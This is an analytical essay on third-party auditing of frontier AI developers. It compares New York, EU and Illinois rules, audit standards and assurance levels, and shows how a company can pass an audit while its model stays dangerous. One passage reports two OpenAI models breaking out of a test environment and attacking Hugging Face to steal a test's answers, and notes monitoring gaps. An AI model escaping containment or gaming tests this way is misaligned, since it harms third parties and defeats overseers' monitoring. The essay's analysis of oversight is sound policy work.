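The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally included an annual audit requirement. The bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on March 27, 2025 required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill's main section. As in SB 1047, that section prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the auditor would have had to consider how dangerous the model was. The attorney general could have seen the full report on request.

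The New York State Legislature kept the audit when it first amended the bill, and let officials obtain the report on request with only the redactions that federal law required. The draft that Illinois senators considered in May 2026 had very similar terms on access, findings and redactions.

A second amendment removed the audit before the New York State Legislature passed the bill in 2025. The final version required only that developers review their own safety protocols each year. It no longer required the protocols to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the company had followed them. The bill still banned unreasonably risky deployment, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but it required no independent auditor to report on whether developers were complying.

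After the governor signed the act, legislators replaced its text with language close to California's. The replacement bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, contains neither an audit requirement nor a ban on unreasonable risk. It requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. California requires only a description, so New York officials have slightly more reason to reject a vague framework.

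New York has put more effort into official supervision. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and issue rules. The office could question a company about its framework, but the act does not require an outsider to examine every large developer each year. The New York State Legislature's *A. 11636*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would add annual third-party verification.

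Virginia has been more cautious. Its House Bill 797 provides for a study and does not require developers to undergo audits.

### Outside testing in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it can cover capable models that those laws miss. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as an option, but the Act does not require it.

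The more specific commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

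Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can skip outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

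Both exceptions have sensible uses. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and there may be no qualified evaluators to hire. But the developer makes the first judgment in each case, by comparing its model with the reference model or by deciding that no candidate is qualified. It must justify that judgment in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

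After release, signatories also commit to giving some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Evaluators can then look for dangers that the released version's safeguards might hide.

This commits developers to outside evaluation of their models, which is less than an audit of the company. The evaluators measure what a model can do, but the developer decides how much risk to accept and whether the results fall within that limit. The code asks companies to arrange internal, and where appropriate external, assurance for their boards about how they manage risk, but it does not require an annual outside opinion on whether they have kept their commitments. An Illinois auditor would give that opinion but might never test the model.

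The AI Office may also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act if information from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

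The European Union's AI Office can test a model, and none of the American state laws gives officials a comparable power. But the office decides when to test, so a developer may go for years without an official evaluation. The table compares these regimes with the Illinois law as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Must an outsider check? | Against what? | Can officials see the full findings? |
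|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Section 10, mainly the developer's own framework | No right under the audit section |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, every year | Safety duties, including a ban on unreasonable risk | Yes, the attorney general on request |
| California SB 53 | In force since 2026 | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No | In a voluntary audit, internal controls needed to comply with state law | The report goes to the company |
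| New York RAISE bill as introduced | Audit removed in 2025 | Yes, every year | Safety duties, including a ban on unreasonable risk | Yes, the attorney general on request |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Only if the AI Office decides to evaluate | The Act's duties and systemic risk | Yes, the AI Office runs the evaluation |
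| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Systemic risks, through tests of the model | The AI Office receives available reports, subject to confidentiality |

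## What must an audit standard specify?

An audit standard works if two competent auditors, examining the same company separately, would reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of AI audits partly by such agreement. For auditors to agree, the standard must specify eight things: the subject matter, criteria, risks covered, unit audited, evidence, materiality, level of assurance and form of the report. Otherwise, each auditor, or each auditor's contract with the client, will specify them differently.

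The criteria usually come from another document, such as the developer's own framework. The standard determines which documents can supply criteria and what an auditor must do when those documents are too vague to use.

### Eight matters to settle in advance

These invented clauses contrast vague and usable wording for an audit of a developer's release decisions.

| Matter | Vague clause | Usable clause |
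|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The company's approach to safety | Whether the company followed its release procedure for every frontier model it released between January 1 and December 31 |
| Criteria | Industry best practices | The version of the framework in force on the date of each decision |
| Risks covered | Serious risks from AI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and theft of model weights |
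| Unit audited | The company's AI systems | Every frontier model, including those used only in-house, and the people who decide on their release |
| Evidence | Sufficient information | For each release, the test logs, the approval record and an interview with the approver; the auditor chooses one test in five and runs it again |
| Materiality | Significant deviations | Any deviation that removed the only check on a listed risk, or that could have changed the release decision |
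| Level of assurance | An independent opinion | Reasonable assurance on the release procedure, limited assurance on security |
| Report | A description of the findings | A conclusion for each risk, the level of assurance, any reservations, and any evidence the company refused to provide |

An audit standard must specify which version of a developer's framework applies on which date, because developers revise their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI used "would" for its commitments in its February 2025 framework but "may" in the August 2025 version. An auditor who judged a March decision against the August version could miss a broken commitment.

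Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The state laws cover a much narrower set of catastrophic risks. Either scope can work, but if the standard doesn't specify one, readers may take a favorable opinion on biological weapons as covering every risk.

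The scope of an audit matters because developers run many versions of their models at once, including previews for partners, custom versions for customers and research models that never leave the company. An auditor could assess the best-known product correctly and still miss a more dangerous version elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the company as a whole, which costs more.

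Evidence ranges from organization charts to the model itself. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort it into four tiers:

- structural, such as organization charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as process documents and approval emails;
- operational, such as staff interviews and watching people work;
- technical, such as test results, system logs and access to the model.

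A reviewer who sees only the structural tier learns how the company intends to govern itself, but little about whether it does so in practice. The standard should also specify who picks the sample of files, because a company that picks its own can choose the ones that make it look best.

Materiality is probably the hardest of the eight to specify. A financial auditor can express it as a sum of money, but safety procedures have no common unit. Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus even on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new certification. The clause in the table defines materiality by consequences instead of size, so skipping the only test on biological weapons would be material, however many other tests the developer ran. Auditors could still disagree about what might have changed a release decision, but that is a much narrower question.

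### The test for suitable criteria

Under the IAASB's rules, accountants must establish that the criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement. This applies to both levels of assurance, so an auditor can't make up for unsuitable criteria by offering only limited assurance, the weaker level. According to ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a short practitioner guide, auditors may presume that established criteria are suitable, but they may not presume this of criteria that the audited company wrote. Frontier AI developers write their own frameworks, even where a statute obliges developers to follow them.

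Suppose a framework contains the commitment "we will apply appropriate mitigations". The five characteristics below follow ICAEW's definitions.

- Relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help users make decisions. The commitment partly passes, because regulators and customers do want to know whether a dangerous model has safeguards. But a finding that the safeguards were "appropriate" would not tell them what the safeguards can stop.
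- Complete criteria omit no factor that could affect the conclusion. The commitment fails, since it doesn't specify which risks or models it covers, or whether the safeguards must be in place before staff start using a model in-house.
- Reliable criteria let similarly qualified auditors measure the same thing in reasonably consistent ways. The commitment fails again. One auditor might accept a filter that stops nine in ten dangerous requests, while another might insist on 999 in a thousand.
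- Neutral criteria are free from bias. Here the company decides what is appropriate, and it can do so after seeing which safeguards it has managed to build.
- Understandable criteria produce clear conclusions. The words are simple, but a reader may take them as a promise that the model is safe, while the company may mean only that it considered the matter.

A better commitment might read: "We will not release a model that crosses our biological-weapons threshold unless an outside tester confirms that our filter blocks at least 99 percent of the requests in the tester's private test set." Two auditors would very likely agree on whether the company had kept this promise. But the test cannot establish that 99 percent is enough, because a promise to block half of the requests would be just as easy to audit.

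AI companies' safety commitments are often vague. Stelling and colleagues, writing for the research organization SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. No company reached 25 percent for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Google DeepMind's framework once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A later version referred only to "historical rates", which an auditor would have to interpret.

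These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully. But the wording matters more to an auditor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that frameworks rarely include the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

### Turning commitments into checks

Homewood and colleagues studied how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework, which they call a compliance review. They leave aside whether the framework itself is good enough. They wrote mainly about voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission, but any auditor working with a vague framework faces the same problem.

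The cheapest of the three proposed methods is to grade each commitment in the developer's framework as written. Readers can easily match the results to the framework, but the grade for a vague commitment, such as one to "appropriate mitigations", depends heavily on the auditor.

A company can instead translate each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can confirm exist. In one of their examples, the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The controls include assigning two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records any deviations.

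The third method grades how mature a process is on a five-level scale. Suppose a company has committed to forecasting when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, it makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results to decide how to prepare. This method suits complicated processes that a yes-or-no question would distort, but it is expensive to set up.

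Both translations make an audit more consistent, and controls are probably the better starting point because accountants and security auditors already use them. But in this proposal the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the audit begins, so the company could turn a demanding commitment into easy checks. A standard could prevent this by having the auditor first report whether the controls, taken together, would fulfill the commitment.

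### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to make clear whether the auditor would have noticed a company that was hiding something. The categories of reasonable and limited assurance do not show this directly.

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A small team tests one AI system, reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The team can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests and obvious gaps between policies and documents, but it is unlikely to discover that staff ignore the documents or that the company has another model it did not mention. The paper concedes that some professions would not call this an audit.

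AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could catch a company that reported only its favorable test results, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, decision or process, and they track the company's computing power to look for undisclosed training. The audit relies on this monitoring working and on at least one of the several auditors being honest and competent, and a sophisticated conspiracy could still defeat it.

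AAL-4 is for situations in which the auditor must assume that the company, or a government behind it, will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would check the hardware for tampering and make surprise inspections. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety. The auditors would take very little on trust, mainly that nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks.

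| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary software interface, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
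| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and to training data | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and the physical hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, even the higher levels would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law about 1 percent of its revenue.

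The dates deserve more caution because those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment soon after the paper appeared, and the one for AAL-2 depended on auditors standardizing their methods and finding ways to protect trade secrets. So reaching mid-2026 does not by itself make AAL-2 audits feasible. The lead author, Brundage, also has a stake in the idea. He explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that he co-founded a nonprofit that aims to make third-party audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

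The scale does not fit the Illinois audit well. AAL-1 is too narrow because the audit concerns a company's compliance across all its frontier models. AAL-2 covers the company more broadly but includes extensive testing that the statute doesn't mention. An Illinois audit based only on records would match none of the four levels. A standard for such audits would need to grade separately how the company is examined and how its models are tested.

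### What existing standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard that AI companies can most readily show to customers. Its requirements include clear responsibilities for AI and documented decisions, but it does not govern the safety of any individual model, according to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*. It lists 38 controls, and each organization states which of them apply to it. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a certificate can cover as little as one department. Anyone relying on a developer's certificate should therefore check whether it covers the teams that train and release frontier models.

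ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) presents it as a way to make those audits consistent and credible. The standard has sections on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, the time an audit should take, checks between certifications, and the suspension of certificates. It is a useful model for a frontier audit standard because it specifies many things that Illinois's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" leaves open. But the audits it governs share the limits of ISO/IEC 42001.

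The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance with no certification, as AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes. A developer can adopt it in its own framework, and an auditor can then check whether the developer followed the guidance. In December 2025, NIST issued a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the profile's recommendations include protecting models and the data pipelines that feed them. The profile could eventually give auditors firmer criteria for security, but not for dangerous capabilities.

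Work aimed specifically at frontier models is at an earlier stage. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts in June to help write a framework covering the whole process of managing frontier AI's unique risks (project INCITS 594202x). The finished framework could replace some of the developers' own wording with established criteria, but it might not specify how auditors should gather evidence or when a deviation is material.

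The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is closer to an audit standard in some respects. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators must disclose who they are, what they tested, what access they lacked and what they were not allowed to publish. Their pay must not depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their own methods. But AEF-1 covers evaluations of models, not audits of a company's compliance.

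### When to write the rules, and who should write them

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that detailed standards would do harm at this stage, because fixed standards go out of date too quickly and competing ones cause confusion. In under a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images, so a safety standard written for the original would no longer have been adequate. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that can write code may pose little biological risk until someone releases better software for designing proteins or viruses.

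Brundage and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve of it. Loose standards make this easier, because if the standard doesn't define success, the client and auditor can define it between them. But detailed standards can encourage companies to satisfy the checklist and neglect the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit stable and revising the methods often.

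Legislators face a similar choice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, points out that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. It treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make.

The two dangers apply to different parts of a standard. Rules on which tests to run and what score is too high depend on the science of measuring dangerous capabilities, but rules on keeping test logs, dating the framework, choosing samples and disclosing missing evidence do not, so they are unlikely to be out of date in a year.

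Results from Stelling and colleagues give this division some support. When they combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, the total was 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analyzing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. This evidence is indirect, since the scores reflect what companies chose to publish. Still, a standard could reasonably be strict about records and governance now and put the tests in an annex that experts revise every few months.

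Someone would have to maintain that annex, which is the best argument for a standing board. Manheim and colleagues propose a board that would develop and update audit methods, consulting both developers and the people AI affects. It would also examine how a company builds its models, along with the finished product. They compare it to the bodies that set rules for nuclear power, medicines and accounting.

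Developers know the technology best, but they have an interest in standards they can pass. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), the later journal version of that paper, argues that industry-led standards lack credibility. Mueller (2025), whose law review article favors AI standards, accepts that industry may capture the process but argues that careful institutional design and government support can manage the problem. This concern is relevant to the INCITS project, which has the public support of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. INCITS has invited academics and civil society to take part, but companies can usually spare more staff for years of committee work.

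Governments would struggle to hire enough experts at public salaries to write the rules themselves. Brundage and colleagues favor a private nonprofit whose standards would need government approval, similar to the board that oversees auditors of listed American companies. It could pay more than a government agency, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Farley and Lansang (2025) also want professional auditors to follow established standards under government oversight. The nonprofit arrangement seems the most promising, because it separates drafting the technical standards from approving them. But it would take time and probably legislation, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.

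In the meantime, auditors could do some of the work. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list every commitment too vague to check, so that the company can rewrite it before the next review. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors reached different conclusions, the board or whoever was then drafting the standard would know which clauses to fix.

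## How can a developer pass its audit while its model stays dangerous?

An auditor compares a company's conduct with stated criteria, so a clean report means only that the conduct met the criteria. Even with an honest company and auditor, the model can still be dangerous if the company wrote weak criteria, if the criteria require a process regardless of its result, or if the danger lies in a system the auditor did not examine. It can also be dangerous if the company's test misses what the model can do, if the auditor dismisses a deviation as immaterial, or if the company loosened its framework before the audit.

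### One model, three kinds of audit

In a hypothetical example, a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 20 percent or more on a hazard test of 200 problems that someone building a biological weapon would have to solve. The developer's staff run the test, the model solves 36 problems (18 percent), and an executive approves its release without the safeguards. An outside team then gives the model the same problems with better instructions, a search tool and ten attempts at each. The model solves 82 of them (41 percent).

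| Audit | What the auditor does | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural audit | Reads the framework, the test log and the approval | The company followed its framework |
| Re-performed test, company's settings | Runs the test again exactly as the staff did | The score of about 18 percent is genuine |
| Re-performed test, stronger settings | Adds the tools and the extra attempts | The model can solve 41 percent of the problems |
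| Audit of the threshold's adequacy | Asks specialists how dangerous a model is at each score | The threshold is too high, because models that score 10 percent already help untrained people past the hardest step |

All four reports could be true of the same model. The Illinois Act requires only the procedural audit.

Repeating the test with the company's settings mainly guards against falsified results, but it could also show that the gap between 18 and 20 percent means little. If the model had an independent 18 percent chance of solving each problem, it would still score 20 percent or more in about a quarter of runs.

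Whether the score of 41 percent shows a breach depends on the framework. If the framework specifies one attempt and no tools, the company complied, and the auditor can only add a warning. If the company committed in the framework to testing the model as a determined attacker would use it, it broke that commitment, and a procedural auditor who understood testing should have noticed this from the log.

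Homewood and colleagues use the term "adequacy review" for an examination of the framework itself. In the example, reviewers would find that the model needed safeguards even at the company's own score of 18 percent. If every problem came from a textbook, specialists could instead conclude that even a model scoring 41 percent added little danger.

### Criteria that the company controls

Developers sometimes explicitly limit outside review to procedure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to a roughly annual third-party review that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Without evaluating the risk assessment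 itself, the reviewer could confirm that the report appeared on time and that both people approved it.

The policy also provides for outside review of the reasoning in the Risk Reports, which comes much closer to judging substantive safety. But Anthropic has to commission such a review in only two situations. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, asks for a review.

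METR examined part of the February 2026 report in this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned the report's survey evidence and said its argument missed a possible danger, a large acceleration of AI research before AI can fully automate it. A reviewer who checked only procedure would have had no reason to raise either point.

OpenAI can meet part of one commitment in its Preparedness Framework by writing a document. In a July article for *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of a model at its highest risk level, Critical, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard and judge whether its plans met it. An auditor could confirm that the company stopped work until the document existed, but the safeguards it describes might still fail.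 The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version commits the company to little because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

### Systems the auditor does not see

Anthropic runs filters that block its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off these filters on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. The setting also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

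An auditor who tested the filters on Anthropic's public products would probably have found them working, and a sample of the safety logs would have contained nothing from the contractors. Anthropic later admitted that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so an auditor who relied on the company's own list of risks would have left those platforms out too. But an auditor who demanded a list of every exemption from the filters and compared it with the raw traffic could well have found the gap. This was a failure of internal controls, which Illinois requires auditors to assess in detail.

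Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

OpenAI's monitoring had a comparable limit. In July 2026, two of its models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. An auditor could have confirmed that this monitoring worked as designed without examining the runs it left out.

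A company can also remove a whole category of harm from the audit's scope. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. The previous version also covered persuasion, including a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The company may address persuasion elsewhere, but an auditor who applied the new framework would have nothing to report about it.

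### Weak tests and disputed deviations

The best-documented compliance dispute is over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating obliged the company to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that its safety framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

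Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including an internal safety advisory group.

A compliance audit would have been useful here. Outsiders could argue only from published documents, while an auditor could have read the advisory group's records and found out whether staff adopted the narrower reading before or after they knew the model's results. Adopting it afterward would make the company look much worse. But an auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading would then have checked that the substitute tests took place and that the experts agreed, which would not establish whether the tests measured autonomy. The models in the July incident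 reportedly operated on their own for days, but they were newer, so their behavior does not prove that the February judgment was wrong.

Judging which deviations are material raises a similar difficulty. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy by October 2024:

- it finished one round of evaluations three days late;
- it replaced some specified tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update;
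- it left basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts;
- it did not design one set of tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Few auditors would dispute this for a three-day delay, which is also the easiest of the four to detect. The judgment is harder to accept for the missing techniques, because omissions of this kind account for the difference between 18 percent and 41 percent in the invented example. An auditor could not tell whether they were material without running the stronger test, or at least asking someone who had.

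### Changing the framework before the audit

The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that expects to break a commitment can therefore withdraw it first, and an auditor who applies the framework in force at the time would correctly report no breach.

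Anthropic made the largest such change in February 2026. In earlier versions of its policy, the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped this pledge, partly because a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors continued.

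The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in narrower circumstances than the old one did, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. An auditor could have reported a failure to pause under the old text without first establishing what other companies were about to build, which the new text would require. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers regarded the change as a broken commitment.

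In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, The Next Web notes, the company reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, an auditor would have had to ask whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better reflect the danger it is worried about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) finds it reasonable to focus on models substituting for experts but worries that the company now considers only that route to a weapon.

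Developers sometimes have good reason to loosen their rules. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had made staff rush. A company that could never relax its rules would also have reason to write only rules that are easy to meet.

A developer can also adopt stricter practices while rewriting its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach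 the Critical level in cybersecurity.

A compliance auditor would have had to decide when the duty to halt began. On August 7 OpenAI had determined only that Astra might be at the Critical level, and smaller-scale training continued. The auditor could compare the dates of the tests, the designation and the new safeguards, and report any period in which the company knew enough to stop but did not. Such a report would be valuable even if the auditor did not judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

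Auditors could similarly list every framework commitment the company had relaxed since the last audit, and state whether any model had crossed an old threshold before or after the change. This would take little technical judgment and make it much harder for a company to avoid a breach by quietly editing the rule. The Illinois Act doesn't require such a list.

### Ritual, targets and audit washing

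In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing through British business and public services. He argued that auditors can seldom inspect the quality of work itself at a reasonable cost, so they inspect the organization's system for controlling it. Organizations respond by producing what auditors can inspect, such as written procedures, indicators and signatures. The audit reassures outsiders, but they may learn little from it about the quality of the work.

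Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. Staff may keep the audited paperwork separate from the real work, so that the audit changes nothing. At an AI developer, a compliance team might maintain perfect files while executives decide on releases without using them. The audit may instead reshape the work to suit the auditor. Safety researchers might then spend their time on tests that give a clean numerical result and neglect open-ended attempts to discover what a model could do. Power explains how audits become rituals but does not establish how often this happens, and his cases long predate frontier AI.

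Goodhart's law describes a related problem with numbers. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from a later essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

In the invented example, a score of 20 percent would cost the developer money and perhaps delay the release, so staff who get 18 percent have little reason to try a search tool or a tenth attempt. Several ways of running the test are defensible, and they can choose the one that takes the least effort without cheating. After a few releases, the score would partly reflect how hard the staff had tried. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose the metrics and criteria, and to protect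 the criteria from gaming.

"Audit washing", a term modeled on "greenwashing", is the use of a weak audit to gain trust that a company has not earned. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argued in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) that an audit may give false assurance unless policymakers specify who conducts it, what it covers, why it is done and what standards it uses. A bad audit can be worse than none, because customers or officials who trust it may stop asking questions.

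This could easily happen in Illinois, where the developer publishes its own summary of the auditor's findings. A headline such as "independent audit confirms compliance with our safety framework" could be true while most readers took it to mean that the models were safe. The ban on misleading statements limits what a company can claim, but it does little to stop readers from drawing the wrong conclusion from an accurate sentence.

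### The defense of procedural audits

Procedural audits catch broken promises, including some important ones. If a company has promised to filter every conversation or test every model before release, an outside check is useful even if nobody has agreed on how dangerous the models are. In the cases of the contractor platforms and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a competent auditor with access could have established facts that the public learned late or still does not know.

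The audits also make false statements riskier. Once an auditor has told a company in writing that it missed a required test, the company can hardly claim full compliance and then rely on the Illinois Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The audits also create a dated record of tests and decisions, which investigators could use after an accident and later auditors could compare from year to year.

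Compliance audits are also feasible now because they do not depend on contested safety benchmarks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued of the Illinois mandate. An auditor who certified safeguards as adequate without a reliable way to measure them could mislead the public more than one who certified only compliance.

Another objection to going further is that no voter or legislator has authorized private auditors to set limits on public risk. An auditor who lowered the hypothetical threshold from 20 percent to 10 percent would be deciding how much risk the public should bear and how much a company should spend to reduce it. Two auditors could also impose different limits on competing developers, which would encourage developers to shop for the most lenient auditor.

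Procedural audits deserve most of this defense if the framework is specific and the auditor looks beyond the paperwork. The argument about democracy is right about thresholds, but it leaves room for some judgments of substance. Auditors can judge on technical grounds whether a test brings out what a model can do and whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. METR, for example, criticized Anthropic's reasoning without setting a limit on acceptable risk.

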